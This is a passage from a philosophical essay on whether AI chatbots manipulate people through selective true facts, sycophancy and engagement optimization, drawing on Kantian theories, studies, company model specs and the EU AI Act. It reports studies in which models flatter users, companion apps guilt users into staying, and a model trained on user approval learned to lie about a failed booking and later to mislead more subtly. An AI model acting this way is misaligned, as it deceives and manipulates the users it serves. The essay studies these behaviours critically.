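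She may also fail to adjust at all, because she can consider only the five facts in front of her. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Those labels disclosed who wrote a message but not what it left out, so a warning about selection might work better. If it doesn't, the disclosed selection is manipulation without falsehood, like the surgeon's comforting word.

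A lawyer in court also gives only one side's facts, but few people would say she manipulates the jury by doing so. The jurors know what her job is, and they will hear the other side from her opponent. The resident talking to a chatbot may never hear the other side, but the chatbot could easily present it by offering the other five facts at the end.

### A system told to change minds

Suppose a cycling group runs the chatbot and has instructed it to shift residents' opinions as far as possible toward closing the street, using only true statements. Suppose too that the town library runs another chatbot, and that when a resident asks it for the best case for closing the street, it gives her the same five facts in the same words.

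If consent is what matters, the two cases differ greatly. The library's user asked for one side and got it. The cycling group's user can end the conversation whenever she likes, but she can't refuse to let the group select her facts if she doesn't know it is doing so. She lacks the "knowledge of what is going on" that Korsgaard's test requires. Kleingeld would ask whether she actually agreed to be part of the group's campaign. A clear notice at the start would largely meet both objections, as long as the group really would accept her leaving. The group is responsible for the undisclosed selection because it gave the instruction.

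Renzo's argument requires us to examine the instruction itself. Telling a system to change someone's mind as much as possible differs from telling it to make her reason badly, because the system would give the resident a complete and balanced account if she would respond best to one. But anyone can see that the five unfavorable facts would weaken the effect, so an instruction to maximize attitude change is in practice an instruction to leave them out. If the group understands this and wants residents to be surer than the evidence warrants, it is a manipulator by Renzo's definition. If it never thought about the matter, it is reckless, like the app's designers.

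Hackenburg and colleagues built something like this system for their 2025 study. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies. A second model, which the researchers had trained on earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the participant's opinion most, and the participant saw only that one. This is very close to what Claudia Mills meant by treating reasons as causal levers. The procedure made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had told them to mislead. Klenk would presumably object to the procedure even when it picked an excellent argument, because it selected replies without regard to whether they revealed any genuine reasons.

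It is less clear that hearing many true claims damages anyone's reasoning. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations of why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little support. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, regardless of what the claims are. The first two explanations are compatible with listeners responding to reasons. The third is a bias, and a persuader who relied on it would be doing what Renzo objects to. The researchers say that their data can't distinguish between these explanations, so we don't know from the experiments whether the AI systems persuaded people by improving their reasoning or by impairing it.

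The participants could still have been responding to reasons even though false claims moved them as much as true ones, because people often have to take others' word for things. A person who believes an accurate train timetable is responding sensibly to it, even though she would have believed a misprint just as readily. But the result does show that listeners depend heavily on whoever built the system to make sure its claims are true.

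For philosophers who think all manipulation contains a deception, the important question is what the resident thinks the chatbot is for. People usually go to chatbots for help, and a chatbot that answers questions seems to offer it, much as Kant's orator seems to offer serious reasoning. If the resident thinks the cycling group's chatbot is a neutral source of information, her false belief helps the group persuade her. But once the group corrects that belief, these philosophers have nothing left to object to, even if she still ends up far too confident.

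Gibert would reach nearly the same verdict for a different reason. She accepts a right not to be misled, so she can say that the group infringes it by hiding the selection. If the group disclosed the selection, she would need to identify another right that the group infringes. Greenspan might still object that the terms of the exchange are unfair. A person who receives 37 checkable claims in 15 minutes can't check many of them, and the debaters couldn't match the AI systems until the researchers slowed the systems down. The objection seems reasonable when the group has designed the conversation to leave the person no time to think, but weak when she can save the transcript and read it the next morning.

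The library's chatbot does well on all four views only because the resident knew what she was asking for. If she had asked whether closing the street would help the shops and received the same five facts, the library would have misled her too, perhaps through carelessness.

### Two attempts to draw the line

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, sets out how the company wants them to behave. It defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. It defines manipulation separately, as an attempt to influence people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency".

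The first definition includes a consent test, so it would probably permit keeping a surprise party secret. Anthropic lists technically true statements and selective emphasis among the methods of deception. On this approach, a chatbot deceives a resident if it gives her five facts out of ten to create a false impression, and we don't need to ask whether it also manipulates her.

Anthropic's definition of manipulation has the familiar problem that most guilt trips and flattery don't bypass anyone's deliberation. Its account of which methods are legitimate is more useful. Claude may share evidence, give arguments, and appeal to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is "accurate and relevant". It may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. These rules would prohibit making someone feel guiltier than she should, even if she thinks carefully before giving in. They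 would also prohibit piling up true claims to make a weak case look strong.

Anthropic adds a disclosure test, under which it is a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, or expects that she would be upset to find out. The second criterion seems better because it concerns what the target would object to. The first, Claude's own comfort, has the same weakness as Dowding and Oprea's test of embarrassment. This matters less than it would in a definition, because Anthropic treats the test only as a rule of thumb.

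Anthropic's honesty rules allow requests like the one to the library. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, both the user and Claude know that it doesn't state Claude's views, so writing it isn't dishonest. But these rules cover only what Claude itself asserts. If a campaigner asks Claude for a one-sided leaflet to send to voters, the voters haven't asked for a one-sided case and may not realize that they are getting one. Whether Claude should help then depends on Anthropic's separate principles about avoiding harm. A Kantian would probably see the campaigner as the one who might be using the voters.

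One of Anthropic's examples is close to the surgeon's case. A person with a difficult diagnosis may want to talk about it without hearing how likely a treatment is to work, and Claude may need to find out gently what the person wants to know. This respects the patient's choice better than deciding for them which figure would be most soothing. However, when Anthropic announced the constitution in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), it acknowledged that the model's outputs might not always follow the constitution.

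Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only under two conditions. The system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The prohibition has applied since February 2, 2025, and the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on it two days later (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*).

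According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The Act therefore lists manipulation and deception separately, so a system can break the law without saying anything false. But the same conditions apply to both, so the distinction matters less than it does under Anthropic's rules.

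The European Commission's guidelines, as the law firm Freshfields summarizes them, treat techniques as subliminal if they can influence a person who remains unaware of the influence, how it works or what it does. This is close to how Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation in general. The guidelines allow "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. They don't treat personalized advertising as manipulative in itself, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

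Unlike Renzo's account, the Act doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the system only needs to have the prohibited effect. This makes the law easier to apply to software that finds a manipulative method by trial and error. If the cycling group's chatbot learned to leave out the unfavorable facts, the group couldn't defend itself just by saying it never told the chatbot to do so.

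The requirement of significant harm would give the group a better defense. A resident who becomes too sure about the effect of a street closure has hardly been harmed, nor has someone who gives 21 pence more to Save the Children. For a Kantian, the absence of harm doesn't settle whether someone was wronged, but a legislature has good reason to look for harm before it bans a product. The requirement would be much easier to meet if a chatbot used five true facts to talk a cancer patient out of an operation he needed.

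## AI assistants that flatter and agree

A chatbot can give people too high an opinion of their own conduct even if nobody has told it to change their minds. AI developers call it sycophancy when a system agrees with users, praises them or validates them more than the facts warrant. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model may exploit quirks in the people who evaluate it instead of giving better responses. Unlike the cycling group, which wanted residents to believe something new, a sycophantic assistant mostly tells users what they already hoped to hear.

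### Agreement with and without falsehood

Some sycophancy involves plain falsehood. A chatbot may agree that Nice is the capital of France because the user said so, or call a clumsy poem brilliant. It is unclear whether a chatbot intends anyone to believe anything, but a company that knowingly offered such a product would be deceiving its customers. A Kantian can object to that using only Kant's argument about the false promise.

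Early research, including Sharma and colleagues (2023), focused on agreement with users' explicit claims. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a broader behavior they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, point of view or self-image. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it validates her while contradicting what she said.

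A model can flatter with true statements. The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. Both remarks are defensible. The most popular human reply was that visitors are expected to take their trash home when a park has no bins.

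Suppose Dana tells a chatbot that she missed her sister's birthday dinner. She had worked five night shifts, decided to stay in bed and didn't call, and her sister waited at the restaurant for an hour. Dana asks whether she was wrong. The chatbot answers that five night shifts would wear anyone out, that she needed the sleep, and that asking the question shows she cares about her sister. All of this is true, but the reply never mentions that her sister waited for an hour or that Dana didn't call.

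If Dana concludes that she did nothing wrong, and the chatbot's makers intended its omissions to have that effect, they have deceived her with true statements. But she may know that she should have called, and the reply may only make her comfortable enough to put off apologizing. In that case she has no false belief about the dinner, and a Kantian who objects has to say that even without deceiving her, the makers can wrong her in the same way the borrower wrongs the lender.

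### How training can reward agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns a general language model into a version of ChatGPT. It first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

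This can produce flattery. Suppose a developer scores two possible replies to Dana out of 10. A frank reply gets 8 for helpfulness and 5 for how much users like it, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If helpfulness makes up 80% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. Training then makes replies like it more common, even though the developer asked only for replies that help people and that people like.

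A reply that people like gets the same score whether it pleased them by helping them or by making excuses for them. This is close to the indifference Klenk describes. It fits Renzo's definition of manipulation less well, because the developer needn't want anyone to reason badly.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thinks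 that including thumbs-up data at all is risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its expert testers said the new version felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks. Its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

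By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, says that OpenAI had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and that the model's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI was careless but didn't set out to exploit anyone's vanity. Withdrawing the update within days also counts against the idea that it was willing to keep users by any means that worked. A company that saw the same problem but kept the model because of its good ratings would have a much weaker defense. However, the earlier version of GPT-4o was also sycophantic. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring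 model for sycophancy when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, for how often they endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, although the forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. In a separate set of problematic actions, such as lying about when one had sent some documents, the models endorsed 47%.

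For the advice requests and the problematic actions, these percentages exclude responses that took no clear side. The median model took a clear side on only 885 of the advice requests, so the percentages don't mean that models endorse nearly everything people tell them.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which the Reddit forum had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either supportive or critical. Participants then rated, on scales of 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing. The table shows how ratings differed between people who received supportive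 replies and those who received critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

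Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. In these messages, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Even so, participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% better. They trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

These results don't show how much of the difference came from flattery, because the experiments had no neutral group. Some of it may have come from the critical replies, which could have made people feel guiltier. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral group would have been hard to create. Nobody had established who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, so someone who decided not to apologize after a supportive conversation may have been misled or may have had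 nothing to apologize for.

For a Kantian, the better evidence of damage to people's reasoning is that the supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. To decide what she owes her sister, Dana needs to think about her sister's evening. A reply that keeps Dana's attention on her own tiredness makes this harder, whatever the right answer is.

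Warmth seems much less worrying. When the researchers varied the tone of the replies, it did not significantly change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. A chatbot could therefore be kind to Dana about her week and still ask how her sister felt.

Newer models may flatter less. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. We can't compare these figures directly with Cheng and colleagues', because Anthropic studied its own users' conversations and had one of its own models grade them. It also used different criteria, such as whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was in proportion to merit.

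Anthropic then trained Claude on artificial conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution. In a test built from real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this improvement came from the new training. The method at least avoids rewarding a reply for pleasing the person who asked.

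### Whether true praise can flatter

Praise is both pleasant and informative. When a friend tells someone that she handled an argument well, she learns something because the friend might have said otherwise. Flattery exploits both her pleasure and her habit of treating approval as evidence.

True praise can still be flattery. Suppose a teacher writes "excellent" on every essay. A student whose essay is excellent has received a true compliment, but she learns nothing from it, because the teacher would have written the same on a bad essay. If she takes it as the teacher's considered opinion, she is relying on a judgment the teacher never made.

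Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that her business plan is good. A candid friend would praise 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, so the friend's praise should raise her estimate to 90/(90 + 30), or 75%. If a chatbot praises 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, its praise should raise her estimate only to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%. If she trusts the chatbot as she would trust the friend, she will be much too confident, even if her plan is good.

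Many people do seem to mistake a sycophantic model's advice for independent advice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in one experiment the replies had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. If they did make this mistake, and the makers were counting on it, this is the kind of hidden deception that some philosophers find in all manipulation.

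The case would be harder if Dana knew that the chatbot excuses nearly everyone and felt better anyway. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this. They told some participants only that an AI system had written the reply, which lowered their trust in it but didn't make them less likely to be influenced. Dana would no longer be deceived, so the objection would have to be that her pleasure in being excused had replaced thinking about her sister.

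Whether the company uses Dana merely as a means also depends on what it gains from this. If the comfort brings her back, the company benefits because she enjoys approval, much as the colleague benefits because the speaker does. But patients also return to a doctor who gives them good advice, so her return alone doesn't support the charge. The charge is plausible only if the company gains by making Dana reason less well about her question, and if it knows this or doesn't care.

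Withholding criticism doesn't always impair someone's reasoning. A man who asks a chatbot to check the spelling in his wedding speech an hour before the ceremony doesn't need to hear that the speech is dull. But Dana asked whether she was wrong, so a reply that avoids the evidence against her doesn't fully answer her question.

### Liking a reply and agreeing to it

Users like sycophantic replies and say they would use the chatbot again, so perhaps they consent to being flattered. Dana is free to close the chatbot and ask a blunter friend. A company whose chatbot criticized her against her wishes might seem more disrespectful than one that gave her what she enjoys.

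A user can like a reply without agreeing to be influenced by it. The lender in Kant's example presumably likes hearing that he will get his money back, but that doesn't mean he consents to what the borrower is doing. On Kleingeld's account, consent has to cover both how someone uses a person and why. A high rating isn't consent to either. It shows that the user was pleased, perhaps because she didn't know what the answer had left out.

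The researchers in the experiments assigned each participant one kind of reply and asked for a rating, so the participants didn't choose flattery over frankness, either. Describing both kinds of adviser beforehand and letting people choose would be a better way to find out what they would agree to.

The thumbs-up button is an even weaker sign of consent. Dana presses it to say she liked an answer, not to ask for whatever answers will make her press it again. Her vote may also help train a model that replies to other people, and her vote can't count as their consent.

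If Dana's sister had described the same evening to the same chatbot and it had supported her too, Dana would probably feel foolish when the sisters compared their conversations, because she had taken its reply to her as a judgment about the dinner. Someone who wanted only sympathy might not mind, since two people can deserve sympathy for the same bad evening.

People can agree to this kind of influence. Dana could write, "I know I should have called her, but I feel terrible tonight and just want some sympathy." The chatbot could then comfort her without bringing up the restaurant, and a Kantian would have little reason to object as long as it answered frankly when she asked for its opinion. Her sister may still be waiting for an apology, which is a reason for Dana to call her, but it doesn't mean the chatbot has used either sister.

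Chatbots often respond to disagreement as if the user had consented to flattery, but disagreeing isn't consent. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and in 9% of those where they didn't. In one conversation, a user asked whether her texts had been anxious and clingy, and an older model changed its answer when she objected. Her displeasure, unlike a new argument, wasn't a good reason to change it.

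### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and its default rules include avoiding sycophancy. A model may adapt its tone to cues in a conversation, but it should depart from defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity only when someone explicitly asks. OpenAI says these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version let users change its default rule against sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that, under that version, the assistant was meant to be a firm sounding board and not a sponge that hands out praise.

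Requiring an explicit request is a good way to distinguish what people like from what they have agreed to. If Dana asks for sympathy, she knows what she will be getting. But OpenAI also lets developers who build products on its models change many of the defaults. A developer could explicitly tell a model to take every user's side without Dana ever seeing that instruction or agreeing to it.

OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists the Spec's five main values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty applies most directly to false agreement and insincere praise. Human agency is a better basis for objecting to the reply Dana received, because every sentence in it was true.

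On the same day, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to use less flattering language, mainly for people on its free and cheapest plans. This may not help someone like Dana much, because tone made little difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, and a chatbot could drop all its compliments and still leave her sister out.

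## AI assistants optimized to hold attention

Engagement optimization means designing or training a system to increase how long, how often or how intensely people use it. A company that makes money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases has a reason to do this, because it usually earns more when people stay longer. The methods may include flattery or lies, but an accurate message at the right moment can also bring people back to a chatbot.

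### Using people without caring whether they agree

In *Microtargeting people as a mere means* (2022), Fleur Jongepier and Jan Willem Wieland apply Kant's ban to political microtargeting, which uses personal data to show different voters different messages. In one experiment they discuss, researchers inferred from people's writing whether they were introverts or extraverts. Introverts responded more to advertisements that made them afraid for the country's safety, and extraverts to enthusiastic ones.

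They adopt Kleingeld's definition of mere use, which depends on whether someone makes his use of another person conditional on her genuine consent. Unlike Kleingeld, they don't require her consent to cover his purpose, because she can object to how he uses her even if she shares that purpose. They also allow a company to care about consent partly for the sake of its reputation, as long as its actions show that it cares. A company doesn't care enough if it keeps people uninformed, makes refusing difficult, or pressures or tricks them. A click on a cookie banner is only weak evidence of genuine consent.

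This definition lets Jongepier and Wieland judge a company before anyone has shown that it did harm. Nobody knows how much microtargeting influenced the Brexit referendum or the 2016 American election, and perhaps nobody ever will. If only the effects mattered, a company that tried to manipulate millions of voters and failed would have done nothing wrong. Jongepier and Wieland quote a colleague who doesn't worry about which shoes personalized advertising makes him buy, but minds the advertisers' "indifferent attitude" towards him.

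Part of Jongepier and Wieland's argument against microtargeting doesn't carry over to assistants. They object to it mainly because it tricks people. A politician can tell one voter that he will curb immigration and another that he will fight discrimination against immigrants. Both may be true, but each voter gets the wrong idea of his priorities. An assistant can hold someone's attention without misleading her. Jongepier and Wieland also think a party should want a vote as a citizen's considered choice. Attention doesn't have to meet that standard, since people often spend an evening on their phones without considering it, and there is nothing wrong with that.

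The definition itself still applies to AI assistants, since it concerns consent and not truth. Jongepier and Wieland think no one has to ask permission when it is clear enough that the other person would agree. Someone who starts chatting in a companion app makes it clear that she wants to chat, and she makes it just as clear that she wants to stop when she says goodbye.

### What companion apps do when people leave

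*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged which of 200 replies from each app were emotionally manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness, produced no manipulative replies.

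They then ran an experiment with 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and sent it a scripted goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes. The third column of the table sorts the replies by truth, which the researchers didn't do, on the assumption that a chatbot has no needs or feelings.

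| Reply to the goodbye | Wording | Does it contain a false claim? | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | No | 16 seconds |
| Hint of something more | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Not if there is something to say | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | Pretends to grab the user's arm | No, since this is open make-believe | 63 seconds |
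| Demand for an answer | Complains that it "didn't even get an answer" | Only if it hadn't asked anything | 55 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | Perhaps, since it adds that they were getting to know each other | 43 seconds |
| Pretended need | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | Yes | 42 seconds |

The most effective of the five manipulative replies hinted at something more, which didn't need a falsehood. The reply with the plainest falsehood was the least effective. People who got the hint stayed out of curiosity, and they didn't report expecting to enjoy the conversation more than people who got a plain farewell. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chatting as after 15.

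These effects are small, and because the researchers told participants to say goodbye, the experiment doesn't show that the replies overcame anyone's own decision to leave. But many people had trouble leaving politely. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which someone wrote back after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person was courteous about it. After the chatbot pretended to grab one person, that person offered to come back after eight that evening.

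Pretending to need the user might work better on people who have known a companion chatbot for months. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said they felt responsible for their companions' emotional well-being, and one said her companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, and more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. These are only correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted the chatbot to send such messages.

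A company that makes a chatbot claim to be lonely so that users will believe it and stay is deceiving them for gain, and Kant's argument about the false promise covers that. But a user may know that her companion is software and still feel guilty about leaving it alone. Like the fundraiser's listener, she would then have an emotion that doesn't suit the situation but isn't based on a false belief.

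Companies also have less reason to give up the accurate tactics. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a plain farewell, 70 after the pretended need, and 43 after the hint of something more, even though people found the hint more manipulative than a plain farewell.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

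Apps like Replika sell companionship, while most people use ChatGPT for other things. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. It also surveyed 4,076 users, a minority of whom considered ChatGPT a friend. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most conversations showed little sign of emotional attachment or dependence. The signs were concentrated in about a tenth of these users, and a few users showed them in more than half of their conversations.

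The same researchers ran a four-week trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the separate report on the trial, found that these differences had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Phang and colleagues had described the voice versions as somewhat better for people than text after accounting for time spent, so the evidence on voice is unsettled.

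People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more often. We can't tell which from the trial. On Jongepier and Wieland's view, we don't need to know this to ask whether the company cared what its users had agreed to.

The experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI systems that sought a relationship with the user to systems that avoided one. People felt more understood by the relationship-seeking systems, relied on them more and confided in them more, even though the quality of the relationship declined over time. Attachment was strongest when the system was only moderately relationship-seeking. A company that adjusted its chatbot's warmth to maximize attachment might therefore end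 up with a chatbot that doesn't seem clingy.

### What a system can learn from its users' approval

An AI system can send manipulative messages that no person wrote. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some were gullible or overly dependent and rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or overly dependent, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a company relying on those tests could have missed the problem.

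In another setting, the model was supposed to book tickets with a broken tool, and it learned to tell users that it had made the booking. The researchers then had a second model screen the training conversations for harmful behavior. The first model stopped lying, but it learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That question contains no false statement, but the user still doesn't know that the tool is broken. Filtering out lies may therefore leave a company with a model that misleads people in less obvious ways.

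The study had no real users, and it rewarded the model for approval rather than time spent. A model trained to lengthen conversations could presumably learn to treat lonely people differently from everyone else, but Williams and colleagues didn't test that.

### An accurate message at the right moment

Suppose Elena has been asking an assistant about her garden and types that she is going to bed. It replies, "Before you go, I can tell you why your tomatoes keep splitting." The statement is true, but the answer, that she waters them irregularly, would have fit in the same message. The company trained the assistant to keep people in conversation, and it learned to withhold useful information until they try to leave. Elena asks about the tomatoes, then asks more questions, and goes to bed 40 minutes late.

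Elena could have closed the app, so she was able to refuse in O'Neill's sense. Korsgaard would also ask whether she knew what was going on. Elena didn't know why the explanation came when it did, though the message might have made her just as curious if she had known. The consent view is strongest in Jongepier and Wieland's version, because Elena had already said that she was leaving. A company that cared about her consent would stop trying to keep her once she said goodbye, but this one trained its assistant to try something else when a user says goodbye.

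Renzo would ask whether the message made Elena reason worse. She wants better tomatoes, so she may have had a good reason to stay another minute. But to decide sensibly, she needed some idea of how useful the explanation was and how long it would take, and the message hid both. So it could damage her decision without giving her a false belief. Still, Renzo wouldn't call it manipulation if the company wanted only longer conversations.

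Philosophers who think all manipulation involves deception could say that Elena mistook the message for a favor when its purpose was to keep her talking. That may be right, but perhaps she never thought about its purpose and just wanted to know about her tomatoes. If so, she had no false belief about it.

Philosophers who deny that this is mere use can say that Elena chose to stay and that the company violated none of her rights by making her curious. Novelists also end chapters at exciting moments, and readers who stay up too late thank them for it. The comparison is fair for a single evening, but people buy thrillers for the suspense, while Elena wanted advice about vegetables. The company also does this to her whenever she tries to leave. So the charge of mere use seems strongest on the consent view. The message would be easy to fix. If the assistant had written, "Water your tomatoes more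 evenly and they'll stop splitting. Good night," it would have helped her without using her goodbye to keep her there.

### Reminders the learner asked for

Tomás, who is learning Portuguese, asks an AI language tutor to remind him to practice at seven every evening and to make him feel a little guilty when he skips a day. The tutor's messages are as well timed as the one Elena received, and they play on his guilt. The company also profits when he practices. But he chose the hour, the method and the purpose, and he can turn the reminders off. As with a coach, he has agreed to pressure to practice, but not to pressure to buy a more expensive plan.

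*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of how AI systems treat users, makes a similar distinction. It uses a language model to look for tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency "beyond what the user actually asked for". These include withholding information the assistant could give at once and making users feel guilty for being away. A special rule applies to users who explicitly asked for a companion. By this standard, the message to Elena is objectionable but Tomás's reminders are not.

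However, asking for reminders doesn't mean agreeing to everything the tutor does. Suppose the company measures how many days in a row people practice, and its software assigns easy lessons because those keep people practicing longest. Tomás could get every reminder he asked for and still be reviewing the words for fruit a year later. The company would then be using his wish to learn Portuguese to keep him as a customer, and he never agreed to that.

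Companion apps raise the same problem. A woman who asks an app to play a devoted boyfriend has probably agreed to hear that he missed her, and she may enjoy a scene in which he begs her to stay. That doesn't mean she wants him to beg whenever she has to go to work.

### The company's maxim

The maxim to judge here is the company's, whatever we think about the software. It might be "To increase the time people spend with our assistant, we will let it use whatever keeps them talking." A company can act on this maxim without intending to manipulate anyone. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that manipulative patterns can arise from training without any explicit design goal, and De Freitas and colleagues say it is unknown whether designers realize how common manipulative farewells are. Some of the lines they recorded may not have been the company's idea, since users create the characters on Character.ai.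 But Jongepier and Wieland argue that ignorance is no excuse when it comes from indifference. In their example, a political party that pays an advertiser a bonus for every extra voter, and never asks how he gets them, can still be using voters merely as means. A company that rewards its software for every extra minute is in much the same position. If Klenk is right, its indifference to people's reasons is also enough to make the influence manipulative. A company that looked for such tactics and honestly missed one has a better defense, at least until it learns about the tactic.

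### Laws on companion systems

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think it was human. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. These rules address the false belief that the chatbot is human, but they do much less about the hint of something more, which can work even on people who know they are talking to an AI.

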